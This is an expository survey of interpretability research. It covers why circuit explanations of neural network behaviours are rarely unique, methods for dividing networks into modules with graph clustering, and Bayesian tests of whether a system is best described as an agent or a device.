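SAEs and parameter decomposition divide up a whole layer or network, but researchers often want to explain a single behaviour, such as closing a bracket. To do this, they look for a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that produces the behaviour. Its nodes can be neurons, attention heads, latents or subcomponents, and its edges are the connections between them. Papers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if each task had only one.

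In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and check each one. They looked for identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats identifiability as a question of what researchers can recover from the evidence rather than what exists. A network could therefore have a single mechanism even if the usual criteria can't single it out.

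### Two ways to search

One strategy is to search first for a circuit, a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, and then work out what each part computes. The other is to start with an algorithm that could produce the behaviour, then search the network for places that might hold its intermediate values.

Circuit error measures success in the first strategy. It is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero. For example, XOR is a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are four possible input pairs, so a circuit that matches the network on three of them has an error of 0.25.

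The second strategy uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Suppose the proposed algorithm for XOR computes P, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and Q, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. It outputs 1 when P and Q are both 1. A researcher who suspects a neuron carries Q can run the network on the input (0, 1), where Q is 1, and record the neuron's activation. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 1), where Q is 0, but replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded one. In the algorithm, switching Q to 1 on this input changes the output from 0 to 1, so the network's output should change the same way.

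Each run can use any of the four inputs, so there are sixteen possible swaps. IIA is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agreed on fourteen of the sixteen, IIA would be 0.875. A perfect mapping has an IIA of 1 for every intermediate value.

### Every explanation of a small XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output to compute XOR. They then tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

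The researchers next looked for interpretations of each perfect circuit as a set of logic gates. Working forward from the inputs, they assigned each neuron a gate consistent with its activations. Often several gates fitted, because activations are continuous and the researcher has to choose the boundary between those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. In another of their XOR networks, one neuron works as a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1) if the boundary is at −0.003, and as a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) if it is at 0.321. The choice affects which gates fit the neurons in the next layer, so the possibilities multiply. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

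For the algorithm-first search, the researchers tested two candidate algorithms by hand. Both had perfect mappings between their intermediate values and groups of neurons. The researchers found 159 minimal ones, meaning that no other perfect mapping strictly contains them. Together, the two strategies produced 45,702 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

These totals depend on when two explanations count as different. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In the other XOR network, they tested all 56 formulas their search allowed and found twelve mappings across four formulas. Two of these formulas, "at least one, and not both" and "neither both nor none", are logically equivalent. Their mappings use the same pairs of neurons and differ only in which activations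 stand for 1. A stricter rule would count these as one algorithm and give a lower total. The explanation would still not be unique, because the first formula has two mappings that place "at least one" in different neurons.

### What raises and lowers the number

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the narrowest networks to 910,000 in the widest, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which they found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping.

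The circuit-first totals are lower bounds. The number of possible circuits grows so fast that the researchers tested only those that left out more than 30 per cent of the network's components. Larger circuits have the most interpretations, so the researchers skipped the circuits that would have added most to the total. They also assigned each gate to a single neuron, never to a group, so even the 45,543 interpretations of the first XOR network are an undercount.

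Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations in one experiment. Networks with three neurons in each hidden layer were trained to compute between one and six logic gates in parallel. A network with more to do was expected to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer spare ones for alternative circuits. The number of explanations per network fell significantly up to four gates but showed no clear trend after that. This gives some reason to hope that networks trained on many tasks are less ambiguous.

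Adding noise to the training inputs had a less straightforward effect.

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Total interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Perfect minimal mappings | 9.86 | 9.89 |

Noise nearly halved the number of circuits, more than doubled the number of interpretations, and left the number of mappings almost unchanged. Whether noise makes a network's explanation less ambiguous therefore depends on which of these one counts. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

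The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of images of digits. They couldn't enumerate the circuits in its wide early layers, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons each and ended in a single output. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the early layers contain even one valid circuit, it can be joined to any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

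### Fourteen subcomponents or 158

A circuit's size can change more than tenfold depending on the test it has to pass, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with VPD. They had divided their language model into subcomponents and wanted to know which ones produced a particular prediction. In one example, the model reads an opening angle bracket, "u", a comma and "v", and gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547.

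Fourteen components were enough to preserve the prediction under the lenient test, which removed all the others at once. A stricter test, in which the prediction also had to survive VPD's random and adversarial masks, raised the number to 158. The researchers repeated the comparison on "The princess lost her crown" and "The prince lost his crown", where the model has to predict the pronoun.

| Predicted token | Probability in the full model | Subcomponents, lenient test | Subcomponents, strict test |
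|---|---|---|---|
| Closing angle bracket | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |
| "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |

The six subcomponents for "her" form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. By themselves they give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. They also work on "The lady lost her crown". But the probability drops below 0.0005 under adversarial masks. The six promote the right word, but they don't include the subcomponents that suppress competing predictions.

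The larger graphs are not exact either. Under adversarial masks, the 150 subcomponents for "her" give it a probability of 0.443, so they still miss some of the computation. The number of subcomponents also depends on how heavily the researchers penalized keeping each one. The penalty weight was 0.09 for "her" and 0.05 for "his" and the bracket, so the difference between 150 and 160 doesn't show that one pronoun is harder to predict than the other.

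The graphs are useful for different purposes. The small one shows the shortest route to the answer that the researchers found, and the large one comes closer to listing everything that affects the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that much circuit research relies on something like the lenient test, which makes networks look simpler than they are.

### Circuits in language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to large language models but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. Several groups have since found multiple circuits for the same behaviour in language models.

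Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2. In this task, the model has to supply the right name in the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues had used to test SAEs. Researchers often use the task to test methods for finding circuits. Chen and colleagues found one subgraph that performed the task, then searched for another while penalizing any edge in the first. The subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each was enough for GPT-2 to produce the right name every time with all other edges removed. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct edges in the two combined. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46.

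The researchers then found twenty such subgraphs, which had an average accuracy above 99 per cent but only eleven edges in common. The penalty on overlap is not the main reason, since the subgraphs from twenty runs without it shared only twenty edges.

A few edges seem to matter more than the rest. Starting from the eleven shared edges, Chen and colleagues found a path of three that by itself chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model hardly affected its accuracy, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. When the researchers barred all three from the search, they could find a good circuit only after dividing the task by the order of the names. Their results support their conclusion that no single edge is indispensable, but the three together look much less replaceable.

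How much the circuits differ also depends on the success criterion. Choosing the right name of two is easier than reproducing the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of criterion with another search method, Edge Pruning. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when circuits only had to get the task right, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the full set of probabilities. The stricter criterion therefore reduced the variation among circuits but still allowed more than one.

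In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested groups of neurons in small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* in which the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. The model then usually ranked the intermediate step above the original answer. Replacing the activations of twelve random neurons never had this effect.

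Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and in many cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. Such non-overlapping subsets existed for 3 of the 10 questions on which the full group worked in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. They were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, appearing in 13 of 15 low-confidence cases but only 4 of 13 high-confidence ones. Yavuz chose the line between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test. The search also covered only the twelve selected neurons, and each model could contain further alternatives elsewhere.

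The answer also depends on the kind of node. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were similar across examples of a task, but also resembled the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Two circuits with few edges in common may carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of words twice and must complete the second copy. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. The circuits had different edges, which could suggest that a model uses different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

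Makou and colleagues tested this by running each circuit on words of every frequency. Edges found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to switch between two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorized answer. In those models, they found differences in both structure and function. The evidence therefore favours a single mechanism for the copying task, even though each Pythia model had fifteen circuits for it.

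In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits that explain indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, varying seven choices that a researcher has to make, including the search method, the way of removing edges and the measure of success. All the settings came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the typical pair of these circuits shared 4 per cent of its edges.

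Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement of which layers mattered most and how widely the circuit was spread, like one a company might file to explain its system to a regulator. The statements differed for 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers (41.1 per cent of circuits), and the second most common attributed it to late layers (28.5 per cent). The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement of only 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they were not just different versions of one mechanism.

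Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but used one search method, with one setting per model, whereas Mahale changed the method and the settings, which produced circuits of 10 to 10,000 edges. Size explains much of the disagreement, but even among circuits of the same size, the layers named as most important differed for 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. These results suggest that some differences between circuits are harmless, but that researchers can't assume a difference is harmless without comparing how the circuits behave.

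### Whether one explanation is needed

Several explanations may be acceptable if each is useful. Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also mention a dispute over a method for locating an algorithm's variables in a network. Critics argued that the method could work by activating pathways that are normally dormant, and so misrepresent the network. Its defenders replied that they could still use it to predict and control what the network did.

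This defence works only if the explanations make the same predictions where it matters, and circuits that give the same output can predict different effects for an intervention. In the bracket example, removing the subcomponents that write the output of the second layer's attention cuts the full model's probability of a closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-subcomponent graph leaves the probability near 1 if everything outside the graph is absent too, but with adversarial masks the probability falls to 0.021. Testing the graph with everything else absent would badly mislead someone who wanted to edit the model.

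Another possible way to choose between circuits is to prefer the smallest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this can settle the choice, and ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation. Circuits can also tie for smallest. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the Qwen model's answer had four neurons, and Yavuz confirmed that four different subsets of that size did so. All four share a partial core of two neurons, but their size gives no reason to prefer any one of them. In the VPD example, preferring the smaller graph would mean choosing the 14 subcomponents that fail the stricter test.

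### Stricter causal abstraction

Méloux and colleagues see more promise in causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA, which concerns whether an algorithm and a network respond in the same way to corresponding interventions. The full theory requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify causally anything it leaves out. Measuring IIA for a few chosen variables requires much less. The full requirement would rule out many circuits that succeed only because the rest of the network is switched off.

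The theory also needs a rule about where in the network researchers may look for a variable. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons is probably too strict, since networks often spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations and look for the variables in the result. They usually require the map to be linear, which restricts the search to directions in activation space.

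Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, some alignment map will match any network perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then still contain all the information about the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute whatever variables the algorithm needs, and the researcher wrongly attributes that computation to the network.

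Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with Pythia models whose weights were still random. These models can't identify indirect objects, yet a non-linear map reached an IIA of 100 per cent for an algorithm that identifies them. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough. This suggests that a map's complexity carries information about the network, but they know of no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but some features, such as those arranged in circles, may not fit a linear map. Stricter causal tests can therefore reduce the number of explanations, but the result depends on an assumption about how networks encode information.

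### Whether two models share an interpretation

Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks work in the same way without first settling on an explanation of either. Sun and Toneva (2026) call this relation interpretive equivalence in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

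Nobody can list every such model, so Sun and Toneva approximate the test by making variants. They start with a circuit for the task and alter parts of the model outside it, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a variant's activations resemble those of another variant of the same model at least as closely as they resemble those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. Each round includes one such comparison for each model, and s is the number of comparisons, over n rounds, in which the variant of the same model was at least as close. The score, called congruity, is

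1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models work in the same way, the variant of the same model should be closer about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If that variant is closer every time, s is 2n and the score is 0. With ten rounds and an s of 13, the score is 0.7.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on the task of deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, for which they knew the solutions. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01. Congruity comes in degrees, so someone counting algorithms could report six or two, depending on how similar two algorithms must be to count as one.

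Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, which earlier studies had found the two families solve with different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. If the measure is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one many times its size. But the measure still requires a circuit, because researchers create the variants by altering the parts outside it. Chen and colleagues found nearly separate circuits for the same task in GPT-2, so a part outside one circuit may belong to another. Sun and Toneva's scores might therefore change if they started from a different circuit.

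The method can also compare two tasks within one model. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech, and found a congruity of 0.48 across all tokens. Scores were significantly higher for closing brackets and for the punctuation at the end of a sentence, where grammar matters more than meaning. For articles and prepositions, they were no higher than average.

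## Dividing a network into modules

Researchers who look for modules try to divide up the whole network, whereas a circuit accounts for one behaviour and leaves out most of it. These researchers sort the units into groups whose members are more strongly connected or correlated with one another than with the rest. If each group did a separate job, researchers could study the groups one at a time and then combine what they learned.

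### Turning a network into a graph

The usual methods come from graph theory, where a graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats each neuron as a node and joins neurons in adjacent layers with edges whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In image networks, the nodes are channels, which are sets of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. The graph depends only on the weights, so researchers can build it without running the network.

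*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) also built graphs from activations. The weight of the edge between two neurons was the squared correlation between their activations over many inputs. Such a graph can connect neurons in the same layer, and it can change with the choice of inputs.

### Two clusters or three

Suppose six neurons, A to F, form three pairs, AB, CD and EF. The edges inside AB and CD each have weight 8, and the edge inside EF has weight 12. Each edge between AB and CD has weight 3, and each edge from those four neurons to E or F has weight 1. Every neuron's degree, the total weight of its edges, is then 16.

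The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how cleanly a division separates the clusters. For each cluster, it divides the weight of the edges that leave by the total degree of the neurons inside, then adds up the results:

n-cut = Σᵢ (weight leaving cluster i) / (total degree of cluster i)

Dividing the graph into ABCD and EF cuts eight edges of weight 1. The total degrees are 64 and 32, so the n-cut is 8/64 + 8/32 = 0.375. Splitting off A alone gives 16/16 + 16/80 = 1.2, which is much worse.

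A large network has far too many possible divisions to test them all, so researchers use an approximate method called spectral clustering. It starts from a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, which here has 1s on the diagonal and minus the edge weight divided by 16 in every other entry. The method then finds the matrix's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that multiplying by the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give similar numbers to strongly connected neurons.

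| Eigenvalue | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.875 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The other three eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.75. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and keeps the first k rows. Each column gives the coordinates of one neuron, and the standard k-means algorithm groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. With k = 2, A, B, C and D are all at (1, 1), while E and F are at (1, −2), so the clusters are ABCD and EF. With k = 3, the third row separates AB from CD.

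The n-cut can't determine the right number of clusters, k, because merging two clusters never raises the n-cut. In the example, it is 0 for one cluster, 0.375 for two and 1.25 for three. Many researchers therefore set k by hand. Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters in their main experiments, and Hod and colleagues used 16 for small networks and 32 for large ones.

Another method uses the eigenvalues to choose the number of clusters. A graph made of three separate pieces has exactly three eigenvalues of zero, so three nearly separate pieces should give three small eigenvalues followed by a jump. Researchers sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for the largest gap between neighbours. In the example, the gaps are 0.375, 0.5, 0.625, 0 and 0.25. The largest gap comes after the third eigenvalue, so the method gives three clusters.

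A third method chooses the division with the highest modularity score, Q. This is the share of edge weight that lies inside clusters, minus the share expected if the edges joined neurons at random without changing their degrees:

Q = Σᵢ [(share of edge weight inside cluster i) − (cluster i's share of total degree)²]

Q is 0.833 − 0.556 = 0.278 for the clusters ABCD and EF, and 0.583 − 0.333 = 0.25 for the three pairs. Maximising Q therefore gives two clusters, while the eigenvalue gap gives three. The two results differ in whether the larger group ABCD is split into the pairs AB and CD.

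Some researchers combine the methods. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes running spectral clustering for every k from 2 to 10 and keeping the division with the highest score on a version of Q that treats positive and negative weights separately. This search can't return a single module, or more than ten.

### Comparison with shuffled weights

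Even a random graph has a best division, so a low n-cut means little without a control. For each trained network, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies with the weights in each layer shuffled, and clustered those too. If the trained network had a lower n-cut than every copy, its clusters came from the arrangement of the weights, not just their sizes.

The experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, small convolutional networks (a common design for images), and a larger convolutional network called VGG. Each network was measured before and after pruning, which removed 90 per cent of its weights. Some were trained with a penalty that discourages large weights by penalising the sum of their absolute values (L1) or squares (L2).

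| Networks | Measurements | Lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no weight penalty | 40 | 40 |
| Fully connected, L1 or L2 penalty | 40 | 7 |
| Small convolutional | 80 | 13 |
| VGG | 50 | 10 |

They also tested six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Clustering beyond chance is therefore common in some kinds of network and rare in others.

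Modules, where they exist, are often far from separate. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of it. In networks trained on handwritten digits with dropout and then pruned, this share was about 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in shuffled copies of those networks.

The test also doesn't determine how many clusters there are. Filan and colleagues repeated it on 40 pruned networks with other values of k, using 320 shuffled copies of each network. At least 37 of the 40 networks scored better than all of their shuffled copies when k was 4, 7 or 10, but none did when k was 2. The same networks could therefore be described as having four, seven, ten or twelve clusters.

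Training alone doesn't create the clusters. Networks that trained on random images but failed to learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When the training set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised it and were more clusterable than their copies. The task also affected clusterability. In one experiment, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could process the two halves separately, and after pruning, all five networks were more clusterable than their copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, three of five were.

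### Similar inputs or similar effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, chose the number of clusters that maximised Q. In 249 networks trained on handwritten digits, the best division of a layer of 64 neurons rarely had more than six clusters. They counted clusters by taking the exponential of the entropy of the cluster sizes, so a very small cluster adds little to the total. Bereska and colleagues later used the same formula to count effective features.

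Researchers measured the similarity of neurons in eight ways. Four upstream measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, and four downstream measures compared how neurons affect the output. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar clusters, but upstream and downstream measures produced very different ones. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, for instance, two neurons could respond to the same pen strokes but push the output towards different digits. Whether they belong to the same module depends on whether modules are defined by similar inputs or similar effects.

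Dropout raised Q more than any weight penalty did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near copies of one another, presumably so that the network could still work when some were switched off. A network can therefore score higher on modularity without having more modules or a clearer division of labour. The same redundancy may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable.

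### Whether a cluster does one job

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks with a known structure to test whether functional specialisation would follow that structure. Each network had two groups of 100 neurons, densely connected within each group, and each group received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. The groups could have specialised completely, because they only needed to exchange whether their digits were odd or even.

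The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually existed. For this design,

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

so the highest possible Q is 0.5. At a Q of 0.35, when about 18 per cent of the possible connections between groups existed, the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures of specialisation, it began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, with about 1 per cent of those connections left. A graph can therefore divide clearly into two modules that do much the same work.

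Disabling parts of a network, known as ablation, is a more direct test of their function. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work by Filan and colleagues, took a network that classifies pictures of clothing, divided it into ten modules, and separately disabled the part of each module in each layer. Some of these parts were clearly important, in that disabling any one of them lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and by more than disabling any of 100 random groups of neurons of the same size. Many others were very small or had little effect. The paper warns that the method gives almost no understanding of what the modules do.

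Hod and colleagues extended the test to a range of image networks, comparing each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Clusters were unusually important more often than expected by chance, but they weren't always more important on average. The neurons in a cluster also tended to respond to the same visual features, though not to the same class of object. This is some evidence of specialisation, but not of a module for each kind of object.

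In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) clustered attention heads in language models by whether they tended to focus sharply on the same inputs. Xu tried five values of k from 4 to 12 and kept the one whose clusters best matched existing labels for the heads. Xu then chose one promising cluster and compared the effect of removing it with that of removing random sets of heads.

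In OLMo 1B, removing a cluster of ten heads cut accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent, while removing ten random heads slightly reduced the model's average prediction error. All four tests on OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B supported the clusters, though one only weakly. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, Xu found a cluster of 22 heads with a real statistical pattern, but removing it improved predictions.

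Heads can be active together because something earlier in the network drives them all, even if they contribute little to the output. Clustering by activity can't distinguish these heads from ones that work together. Even the successful tests support only the one cluster that Xu removed from each division, so they don't confirm the number of clusters. Whole heads may also be the wrong units, since the mechanisms that VPD finds often span several heads.

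### Modules that aren't groups of neurons

All these methods assign whole neurons or heads to modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that a network can have modules even if every neuron belongs to several. They define modules as subspaces, or sets of directions in activation space. They test for them using double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience, in which removing one module should harm one task and spare another, and removing a second module should do the reverse.

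Researchers trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on eleven tasks and compared two of the tasks. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite a stimulus. In the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Networks with the tanh nonlinearity scored 0.00 for double dissociation when the modules had to be groups of neurons, because removing a group did too much damage to the wrong task. The score rose to 0.37 when the researchers could rotate the activation space first, and to 0.47 when they could also stretch it. Networks with another nonlinearity, softplus, scored 0.59 even with groups of neurons.

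The tanh networks therefore have no modules for these two tasks under one definition and two modules under another. Saha and colleagues set the number at two by choosing two tasks, searching for a subspace for each and leaving everything else in a remainder. They also separated style from content in vision models, and grammar from meaning in language models. Their evidence there is weaker, because they checked whether similar inputs lay close together in each subspace instead of removing the subspace and measuring the damage.

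### Training a network to have modules

Researchers can also change the training so that modules form. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections (*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). On many simple tasks, the resulting networks had modules visible in a drawing of the network.

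Some methods fix the number of modules in advance. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) splits a layer into a chosen number of blocks and trains the network to use only one block for each input. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes a penalty on the information shared by two preset groups of neurons. An algorithm that maximised Q without being given the groups recovered them with an agreement of 0.926 out of 1, compared with 0.018 for networks trained without the penalty. This shows that clustering can find modules where they exist, but the researchers had set the number at two.

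Penalties can also make a network less accurate. Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of a small network's Laplacian. After pruning, the average n-cut was 5.51, compared with 7.11 without the penalty, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, defined modules by task. They trained networks to compute five arithmetic rules at once, silenced each weight in turn, and kept the weights that mattered most for each rule. With an L1 penalty, the weights kept for one rule computed that rule well but the others less well. Specialisation developed mainly in the last hidden layer, while the first still served several rules.

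The L1 penalty had the opposite effect in the fully connected networks that Filan and colleagues trained on images, where none of the 20 measurements with that penalty beat the shuffled copies. The two studies used different tasks and different definitions of "module". Spectral clustering puts each neuron in exactly one cluster, whereas Shi and colleagues let one weight serve several rules. Their networks have five modules if each rule counts as one, or up to 31 if the weights are grouped by exactly which rules they serve.

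*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) describes a way to produce modules without setting their number. The researchers trained networks with four inputs to compute a different function of each input, and added random noise to the neurons during training. Noise of constant size produced no modules, but when the noise grew with a neuron's activation, the connections separated into four groups, one for each function.

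A network without modules can let irrelevant inputs affect an output as long as their effects cancel. Noise upsets the cancellation, so keeping the inputs apart reduces the error. The researchers derived a penalty that has a similar effect without any noise:

penalty = Σ (outgoing weight)² × (activation)²

The penalty is largest for neurons that are strongly active and have strong outgoing connections. An ordinary L2 penalty, which leaves out the activation, produced no modules.

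Qian and colleagues built a graph that joined neurons with similar incoming weights, and used the largest eigenvalue gap to count modules. The number of modules depended on the task. When two of the inputs had to be mixed before the functions were applied, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When the mixing came after the functions, the layers had four modules until the last one, where the network did the mixing.

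These are the best conditions for counting modules, because the researchers knew how many parts the task had and the parts were independent. Even so, the training data needed for the modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of functions. With too little data, a network trained with this penalty can lack clear modules even though its task has separate parts.

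## Counting agents inside a system

Some researchers go beyond modules and describe parts of a system as subagents, meaning parts with their own goals or beliefs. To count subagents, they need a rule for what makes something an agent and another for where one agent ends and the next begins.

### The intentional stance

Much of this work starts from Daniel Dennett's account of how people explain behaviour. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its construction and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on its beliefs and desires. People can take either stance towards the same system and usually take the one that works better.

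*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics explains it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". A program that plays Go well is easier to describe by its goal, "it wants to win", than by its mechanism, which for the neural network that chooses AlphaGo's moves would be mostly a long list of weights.

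### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that its actions mostly serve. An observer lists the devices and agents worth considering and works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

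P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the behaviour over all the agents, and D is the average over all the devices. Both averages give more weight to the candidates the observer considers more likely.

The test used a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its last move and the kind of square ahead determine its next move. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion possible rules. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and occasionally makes mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithms of A and D for several paths, so a lower number means a better explanation.

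| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

For the direct path to a balloon, the difference of about 6.9 means odds of roughly 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The evidence from the random path is much weaker, and gives a 92 per cent probability that a device produced the path.

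The score for the path in the last row depends on whether agents can change goals. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the score is 92.1 and the device is the better description. Orseau and colleagues therefore allowed agents to change goals occasionally, which reduced the score to 30.3. They describe the result as one agent that changed its mind. But the calculation averages over sequences of goals, and it would be the same if two agents took turns controlling the triangle, so it can show that the path looks purposeful but not how many agents produced it.

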